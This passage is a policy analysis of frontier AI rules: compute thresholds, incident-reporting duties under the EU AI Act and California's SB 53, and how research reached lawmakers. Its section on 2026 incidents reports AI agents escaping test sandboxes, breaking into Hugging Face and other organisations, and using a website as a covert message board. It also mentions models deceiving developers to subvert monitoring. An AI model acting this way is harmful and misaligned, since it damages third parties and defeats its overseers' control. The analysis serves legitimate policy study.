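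The executive order had a smaller margin, because 10^26 was only about five times GPT-4's training computation. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so at fivefold annual growth the first model above the threshold should have appeared around March 2024. Heim and Koessler reported in July that no developer had officially announced one. Growth rates are averages, and developers don't always publish their figures, so the calculation can easily be wrong by several months for a particular model.

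The European threshold left no margin above existing models, and the number of models over it grew quickly. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing 10^25, and of a few others that had probably done so. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had counted more than 30 such models worldwide. Clark had estimated that reaching 10^25 cost only about $10 million, and he had expected the EU to end up regulating far more companies than it had planned.

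Extrapolating these trends gives median estimates of 165 models above 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. By then, even the American threshold of 10^26 would cover many models far from the frontier.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect because they reduce the computation needed for a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which nine months of algorithmic improvement is equivalent to doubling training computation. At that rate, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would have needed only 10^25 about 30 months later, in April 2026. A fixed threshold therefore becomes too low for a regulator who wants to cover only the leading models and too high for one who wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability.

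Heim and Koessler do not think it is obvious whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. Better defences could justify a higher threshold even if models with the same abilities become cheaper to train, while weaker institutions could justify a lower one. Supervision also costs more as more companies cross the threshold.

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically. A regulator would examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. The EU already defines the risk of poverty similarly, as an income below 60% of the median, so the line rises with wages. A related option is to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The median extrapolation suggests that this would cover a stable 14 to 16 models in the coming years, which a regulator could staff for.

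A moving threshold has drawbacks too. Whether the law covers a developer would depend on what its competitors train, which the developer may not know when it plans a training run. A ranking also doesn't measure danger, so the regulator would examine the best models of 2028 even if they were harmless, and would miss the fiftieth best even if it could help someone make a weapon.

### Who can change the numbers

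All three laws anticipated revision, but they gave the power to different bodies.

| Text | Who can change the threshold | How |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | By setting new technical conditions, with regular updates |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | By a delegated act, without a new law |
| SB 53 | California's legislature | By amending the statute, after yearly advice from a state department |

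Heim and Koessler wanted the US government to review its thresholds at least every couple of months. In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to put the order's reporting duty into effect. The rule was not yet final, and the original thresholds were still in place, when the president revoked the order in January 2025.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. This instruction is unclear because algorithmic improvements call for a lower threshold if the aim is to catch a certain level of capability, while keeping up with the state of the art means raising it. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^25 FLOP, but they do not make a model trained with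 that much compute more capable.

France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on domestic companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Clark had already guessed that a large model from the French company Mistral cost more than the $10 million needed to reach the current threshold. Outside government, Yoshua Bengio, who had helped write the code of practice, also favoured revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

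The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note then listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and gave less priority to revising the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change. Tens of models were expected to cross 10^25 in the following months, and enforcement was due to begin in August.

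Delaying a change to the threshold lets developers plan around a fixed number. But a model trained in 2026 with as much computation as Meta used in 2024 is presumed to be one of the most advanced in the world, which is no longer plausible on computation alone. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove that presumption for Llama 3.1 405B and match California's threshold. It would also exclude newer models that match or exceed GPT-4 with less computation, unless the Commission classified them individually.

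California has not yet had to decide whether to change its threshold. Its Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will have to vote on any new number.

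## Incident reporting: an early proposal with a late legal duty

Incident reporting is meant to stop something that has already gone wrong from happening again elsewhere, while compute thresholds and evaluations are meant to identify dangerous models before they do damage. In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues published a report recommending that AI developers share information about incidents and use red-teaming. The 2023 executive order included red-teaming but did not require developers to report incidents. No American law required incident reporting for frontier models until California enacted SB 53 in September 2025.

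### How a reporting system works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

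The United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots and air traffic controllers report voluntarily to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, which can fine them or suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details, adds the reports to a public database and alerts the industry to urgent hazards. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must immediately notify a separate investigating body of accidents.

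Aviation has a compulsory reporting channel for rare, severe events and a voluntary one for near misses, which are much more common. The two would be hard to combine because investigators need to know quickly who was involved in a crash, but pilots are more likely to admit mistakes if they won't be punished for them.

Anyone designing an incident reporting system for AI has to make similar choices. If only disasters count as incidents, the authority learns of each problem too late to prevent the first disaster, but if every odd output counts, it receives more reports than its staff can read. A short deadline gives the authority early warning, but the first report will be incomplete, so the developer needs a way to add to it. Confidentiality encourages developers to be candid, but other developers learn nothing unless someone publishes the lessons.

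The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 lists early warning, accountability, prompt correction and transparency as the purposes of the AI Act's reporting duty on high-risk systems, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. These purposes can conflict, since a company that expects to be held accountable has a reason to report less. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals for such systems had different and sometimes conflicting goals, and that no comprehensive analysis had examined which design suited which circumstances.

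### From a recommendation to a common form

Brundage and colleagues defined incidents broadly, as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. They recognised that a company that is alone in disclosing its failures risks its reputation while its competitors benefit. They therefore suggested shared channels, some of which would keep the company's name confidential.

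Seven months later, Sean McGregor described a working collection, the AI Incident Database, in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (November 2020). McGregor took aviation as a model for this public, searchable archive and argued that AI companies kept repeating mistakes because their industry had no shared record of them. The database already held more than 1,000 reports, although several could describe the same incident. November 2020 is the method date because developers and officials could then see how to record AI failures in one place.

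The archive relied largely on news coverage, so developers could use it to learn about other companies' public failures but not about failures inside those companies' laboratories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched a monitor in late 2023 that has the same limitation because its software searches the news for AI incidents.

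In May 2024 the OECD published definitions that separate an incident, which leads to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that authorities in different countries could compare their records. By then the EU had passed a law with its own definition.

### What the laws require

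The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 required providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to report serious incidents within 15 days. The draft came only a year after the recommendation by Brundage and colleagues, but it hardly touched general-purpose models. The first government text on incident reporting for them was a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 group of large economies published on 30 October 2023. It called on developers of advanced AI to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents.

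Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed the same day, did not require developers to report incidents. In health care, it directed the responsible department to create a framework for identifying clinical errors caused by AI and to specify a central repository for incidents that harmed patients. The closest provision outside health care directed the Department of Homeland Security to collect reports of AI-related intellectual property theft, which is a crime against developers rather than harm caused by their models.

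The AI Act as enacted in June 2024 has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days, so the code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it.

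California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", and most of the main categories listed by the law firm Goodwin (2025) require someone to have been hurt. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

| Text | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
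|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Incidents leading to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 55 (systemic-risk models) | The same | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
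| EU code of practice | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The same |
| SB 53 (California) | Theft or alteration of a model, or loss of control over it, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority |
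| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | The same as California | 72 hours | A state agency |

These periods start from different events. The code's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, although a California Assembly committee analysis described them as running from the incident itself. If a developer discovers in September what its model did in May, counting from discovery makes the deadline about four months later. Starting from discovery is fairer to the developer, but a company with poor monitoring can go a long time before any deadline applies.

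The reports also differ in content. In the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Amended reports are optional. The European code requires companies to report the chain of events and an analysis of the cause. They must provide updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then file a final report within 60 days.

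Members of the public can also report incidents through California's portal, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only the reports from developers. The EU has an anonymous channel for people with inside knowledge of a general-purpose model's provider, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. The EU's general complaints tool does not cover the rules for those models.

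### Why the American duty took five years

The delay of about five years applies to the United States. In Europe, the same act wrote both incident reporting and red-teaming into law, and much of the wait for both arose because the proposal came so early. It remains unclear why the executive order left incident reporting out, and why another 23 months passed before an American state required it.

The lack of an agreed definition of an AI incident probably affected what the laws cover more than when they passed. It may be one reason for the delay, since the OECD did not publish its definitions until seven months after the order. But the Commission had already defined a serious incident in 2021, and the order's drafters adopted red-teaming while researchers still disagreed about what that meant. California then wrote its own definition of an incident even though the OECD's was available.

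There was no shortage of possible recipients either. The Department of Commerce was already going to receive companies' red-teaming results and could presumably have received incident reports too. California gave the task to an existing office that also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Staffing an agency with people who can understand the reports and act on them is harder than designating one in a statute. That difficulty affects how well a reporting duty works, but it did not prevent California from enacting one.

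Company reluctance fits the American record better. Senator Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required incident reports within 72 hours, but OpenAI's leadership opposed it and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* relays a report that SB 53 weakened a requirement to report all incidents. That overstates SB 1047's requirement, which covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Still, SB 1047 would have applied before anyone was hurt, while three of SB 53's four categories require actual harm.

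The veto accounts for 12 of the 65 months between the proposal and SB 53. It is weaker evidence about incident reporting in particular, because SB 1047 also required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom said he objected because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, so not all companies opposed a reporting duty, at least a narrow one.

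The scarcity of dramatic incidents also made a strong duty harder to pass. Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom in 2024 that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". The EU and California both legislated before the incidents of 2026, so some duty could evidently pass without a disaster. But legislators had little answer to the objection that a broad duty would burden companies to guard against imaginary events.

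Reluctance and the lack of incidents probably reinforced each other. Without a duty to report, the public heard mainly about failures that companies chose to reveal or outsiders happened to notice. The small number of known incidents then made a duty seem unnecessary.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help, then announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

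An Anthropic manager told a California hearing that the company had then reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models got into the systems of real organisations, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The incidents dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had not noticed them until another company's incident prompted the review.

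Two more cases involving OpenAI's agents came to light in September. In both, outsiders made the incident public months after it happened.

| Incident | When it happened | How it became public | Did the developer report it to the EU's AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 21 July | Yes, before its public statement |
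| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | Anthropic informed the Commission before its public statement |
| OpenAI's agents use a German website as a message board | May | Reuters reported it on 4 September | No |
| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems, a software registry | May | Independent researchers published an account on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |

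Commission officials confirmed that the Commission had early notice of the first two incidents, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told the Commission before its statement on 21 July, it easily met the code's five-day deadline. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reports.

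#### Was a report due in Europe?

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face case was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition gives some reason to expect this, because an incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. A break-in at a company's working systems can plausibly meet that test, but a failed attempt may not, even if it reveals the same dangerous behaviour.

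The RubyGems case is close to this threshold. The researchers said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. By OpenAI's account, there was no serious harm to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require reporting, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly.

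It is also unclear whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing, because its duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place a model on the European market. OpenAI had already released one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, but another was unreleased. If an unreleased model had acted alone, its developer would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report the attack.

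#### Was a report due in the United States?

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German website. KQED partly attributes the lack of coverage to an express exclusion for the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to deceptive behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

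Arnold and Llerena examine this category closely because it is the only one that does not require physical injury or catastrophic harm. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to produce it, and it must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met the first two conditions, but they consider the last the hardest to satisfy because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

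A developer would often need a full investigation to know whether all these conditions applied. Arnold and Llerena object that the report should come first, because it is supposed to help officials decide whether to investigate. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made no difference, since no deadline applies to an incident outside the definition. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027 in any case.

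Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because the bill's definition included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. But prosecutors would still have had to show that the attack increased the risk of critical harm, which is close to the condition that Arnold and Llerena find hardest to meet under SB 53.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A duty to report every phishing email at an AI company would make the useful reports hard to find. But the Hugging Face attack was not routine, and a rule could cover a developer's own models breaking into other companies without covering ordinary computer crime.

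### What California has received

The public cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the reporting portal but gives no count, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's list of agency reports, California Agency Reports, shows none filed so far.

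The annual report may not reveal much, because the office must anonymise and combine the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. LAist notes that companies commonly use trade secrecy to avoid sharing information about their models. If the report lists no incidents, it will be hard to know whether none occurred, none met the definition or companies failed to report them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

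Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally, normally every three months. These could contain early signs of a problem like the one at OpenAI. But the clause that lets officials pass information to the legislature, the governor and the federal government mentions incident reports and employees' reports, not these summaries.

California has learned more through an investigation. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The state is suing under public nuisance and unfair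 competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither requires the state to show that OpenAI should have filed an incident report.

The figure of 80 is an allegation and may include minor events. If it is roughly right, the public, and probably the reporting office, did not know about most of these incidents. Legislators relying only on the disclosed cases would have badly underestimated how often such incidents happened.

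### Proposals for a wider duty

In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the stronger bill, called for California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats how to sort incoming reports as a design decision that California needs to make early.

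Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they would require reports of any event likely to change officials' understanding of the risks. A model's unexpected success at hacking would qualify, and officials could drop that category once they understood it well. This standard makes good use of reports, but it is vague for a company facing a penalty, so Arnold and Llerena would let an agency write and update more specific rules.

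They also propose ways to reduce the burden of reporting. A developer dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. For less urgent events, it could send periodic reports, which the law might allow companies to combine and anonymise. Such reports would resemble those in aviation's voluntary channel. But officials could not have learned from anonymous totals which company needed to change its testing after the attack on Hugging Face, so the most serious cases would still require named reports.

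A wider duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report only when a risk assessment finds something, it can avoid reporting by doing a superficial assessment or none. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments to prevent this. Anthropic's three cases, for example, became known because it searched its logs, and a company that had not searched would have had nothing to disclose.

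*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes extending reporting to less powerful models. It cites University of Toronto research from June 2026 showing that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. Such models can be well below a compute threshold. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

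Matias and Zhang argue that the rules should account for how independently an AI system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They would also share responsibility for reporting among everyone who supplies or deploys the system. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on their own machines, and the developer may never learn of an incident that the company using the model is better placed to notice. Sharing the responsibility would bring in many small businesses that have never dealt with an AI regulator, so Matias and Zhang want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

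They also argue that no standards exist for AI incidents. The OECD's framework gives authorities a common set of fields, but it does not establish how to investigate an incident or verify a company's account. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods reward models for misleading the people who examine them, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. This problem weakens both testing and incident investigation.

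### The lag from each start date

The table counts whole calendar months from the proposal by Brundage and colleagues and from McGregor's description of the AI Incident Database.

| End date | From the proposal, April 2020 | From the method, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First government text for high-risk systems: draft AI Act, April 2021 | 12 months | 5 months |
| First government text for advanced general-purpose models: G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | 42 months | 35 months |
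| Enactment in the EU: AI Act, June 2024 | 50 months | 43 months |
| Application in the EU for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 64 months | 57 months |
| Enactment in California: SB 53, September 2025 | 65 months | 58 months |
| Application in California, January 2026 | 69 months | 62 months |
| Enforcement in the EU for new general-purpose models, August 2026 | 76 months | 69 months |

The last row uses 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the method date is instead February 2025, when the OECD published a common reporting form, the lag is minus eight months for the AI Act and seven months for SB 53.

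The 2020 proposal also covered behaviour that could cause harm but had not yet. None of the European or American laws in the table imposes a general duty on developers to report such near misses, so the lag for that part of the proposal had reached at least 79 months by November 2026.

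## How research reached the people who wrote the rules

In April 2020 Miles Brundage and his co-authors recommended that AI developers share information about incidents. In March 2025 he reviewed the draft of a report that advised California to set up an incident-reporting system, and that September the state made some reports compulsory. The path from research to law is rarely this easy to trace. Ideas reached drafters through companies that already used them, experts whom governments asked to write or advise, people who changed jobs, and citations. Many ideas took several of these routes.

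### Company practice written into law

Safety frameworks went from company policy to statute in two years, counting from Anthropic's first version in September 2023 to SB 53 in September 2025. Legislators could read the companies' own documents to see what a framework contained, and could expect less resistance to a duty that the largest developers already claimed to fulfil. CSIS calls the relationship between company practice and law "coevolution". It found four measures in every text it compared: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of the model's risks, and steps to reduce them.

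Companies also addressed legislators directly. In July 2025, while California was revising SB 53, Anthropic published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a template for state, federal or international law. The template covered only the largest developers and mainly required them to disclose their safety practices. SB 53 took the same approach less than three months later, but it also requires developers to explain how they protect their models from theft. CSIS found no security measures in Anthropic's proposal.

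Governments also influenced companies. The Seoul commitments of 2024 probably came out of weeks of negotiation with the companies that signed them. CSIS reports that the American executive order's compute threshold became a benchmark for the Europeans negotiating the AI Act, which supports Hooker's suspicion that one threshold influenced the other. CSIS doubts that Europe exported its rules to the United States, and points instead to the same few companies, academics and campaign groups taking part in all the negotiations between autumn 2023 and 2025. This overlap makes it hard to establish who copied whom.

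Lawmakers copied from each other much faster. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, three months after California's SB 53, and its final version uses California's revenue test instead of an earlier test based on training costs. A Massachusetts bill adopted the same test. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which the mildest version to pass became the standard for the rest. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal law that has the same core measures and would also block state laws on AI development for three years.

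This route favours ideas that companies find tolerable. A measure that several companies already use is evidently workable, which is a good reason to prefer it. But a company has little reason to test a rule that would let someone else stop its product, so such a rule reaches the legislature with no record of working. The newer American bills dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS attributes the loss of deployment bans mainly to industry opposition. Illinois did keep mandatory outside evaluation, so company practice does not fully determine what can pass.

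### Researchers as drafters: the European code

In Europe, some of the researchers wrote the rules themselves. According to CSIS, legislators had left the details of the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models to the code of practice because generative AI was so new.

Drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI began on 30 September 2024, the day after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and policy researchers, to lead four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with identifying risks, reducing them by technical means and managing them inside companies. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on each draft. Providers of general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate workshops.

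The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act and 23 days before the duties began to apply. The process took a little over nine months.

The first draft of the code listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final code requires every signatory to examine four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must consider for themselves whether their models pose other risks, such as to fundamental rights. The final code kept the duty to hire outside evaluators but narrowed its scope somewhat. It was also split into three separate chapters, so xAI could sign just one.

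A researcher who helps draft the rules does not need to persuade an official to read a paper. Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical measures, had co-written the May 2023 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations. The code appeared 26 months after that paper, but for 16 of those months there was no drafting process for him to join. The chairs could specify how a provider should evaluate a model, but they could not change the compute threshold or create a new duty.

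The chairs also had no agreed scientific position to write down. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that the AI field has ways to produce evidence and a few ways to summarise it, but no established way for scientists to reach a consensus on policy. Bommasani, who was a vice-chair of the code's transparency group, wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to lead this work and learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors meet repeatedly, discuss their disagreements and publish the ones they can't resolve. That model is demanding, however, because the panel has taken 37 years to produce six main reports, and the code's chairs had nine months.

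### A veto, a commissioned report and a second bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered developers of the most expensive models, owners of the computing clusters that trained them, and auditors. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to be able to turn off models they directly controlled. European experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

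In his 29 September message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computation. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large one. He added that any Californian law had to be "based on empirical evidence and science".

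He asked three scholars to help supply the evidence: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group circulated a draft on 18 March 2025, took comments, and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The report set out eight principles and took no position on any bill.

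The report counted historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harm. In medicine, policymakers often rely on randomised trials, but Bommasani and colleagues considered the science of AI too immature for that standard. The broader definition mattered for Newsom's demand because a government that accepts only observed harm as evidence cannot act until the catastrophe he wanted to prevent has happened.

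| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Working group's report, June 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, cluster operators and auditors | Thresholds should fit the purpose of the rule and be easy to revise or replace | Developers only |
| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | Legal protection for outside evaluators | Developers disclose any use of outside evaluators |
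| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | A reporting system, linked to existing authorities where possible | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, including some contractors | Clear protection | Protected |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | Not among the principles | No requirement |
| Supervision | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing powers may be enough | An existing emergency office and the Attorney General |

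SB 53 resembles the report more than it resembles SB 1047. Senator Wiener's new bill at first contained little more than whistleblower protection and plans for a public computing cluster. In July 2025, about three weeks after the final report, he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and announced that he had based them on the working group's recommendations. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, also traces the law's approach to the report, although the study and the report share several authors.

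Wiener also had a political reason to credit the report, because he needed the signature of the governor who had commissioned it. SB 1047 had already included published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so the working group did not introduce them to the legislature. The group's main contribution was probably to show which parts of the old bill experts chosen by the governor would support.

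Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The working group took more than eight months of that year, and he signed the bill 104 days after the group's final report. Californian statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, so most of SB 1047 would have applied from January 2025, a year before SB 53 did. SB 1047's compulsory audits would have begun in January 2026.

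The changes in substance do not match Newsom's reasons for the veto very well. He had objected to a threshold that excluded small, specialised models, but SB 53 excludes them too. One version of the bill would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, so that legislators could extend the law to them. CSIS thinks this could have eased Newsom's concern, but legislators dropped it. The duties changed far more than the threshold, as the new bill had no shutdown requirement, audits or new board.

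A sceptic could conclude that SB 1047 failed because companies opposed it, and that the call for evidence was a polite way to refuse. More charitably, Newsom could consistently reject a crude threshold in one bill and accept it in the other, because it does less damage when the duties it triggers are light. Both readings suggest that more evidence alone would not have saved SB 1047.

### People who carried the ideas

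Several of the researchers behind the early proposals later took official or advisory roles in Europe and California.

| Researcher | Earlier research | Later role | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Report recommending red-teaming and incident sharing, April 2020 | Reviewer of the California report's draft, March 2025 | 59 months |
| Yoshua Bengio | Paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, May 2023 | Working-group chair for the EU code, September 2024 | 16 months |
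| Yoshua Bengio | The same paper | Reviewer of the California report's draft, March 2025 | 22 months |
| Markus Anderljung | Paper suggesting a threshold of 10^26 operations, July 2023 | Working-group vice-chair for the EU code, September 2024 | 14 months |
| Markus Anderljung | The same paper | Reviewer of the California report's draft, March 2025 | 20 months |

Access alone does not prove influence. Bommasani helped lead the code's work on transparency and was a lead writer of the California report, which made transparency one of its main themes. This kind of overlap could make two laws look like independent confirmation of an idea when they are not.

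People kept moving between research, government and industry after the laws passed, including some who had advised on how to apply SB 53. According to the author notes in *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Cuéllar moved to Anthropic and a member of the advisory group moved to OpenAI, both of which the office supervises. Two other writers went to Coefficient Giving, a foundation that pays for much AI safety research.

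In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, mainly through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. These fellowships give a government office a temporary specialist whose salary comes from outside. The foundation, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In December 2023 Politico reported that staff of RAND, a large research organisation, had helped draft the reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

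Critics thought a wealthy donor was buying influence over how laws were written. They feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that strict rules for powerful models would protect the leading companies from new competitors. The foundation had links to some of those companies, and had, for example, given money to OpenAI in its early years.

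RAND replied that sharing its research with policymakers was part of its job. Defenders of the fellowships add that Congress has few technical staff and that a fellow works for the host office, not the donor. If the government doesn't pay for expertise, someone else will provide it, and the most obvious alternative to the donors is the AI companies.

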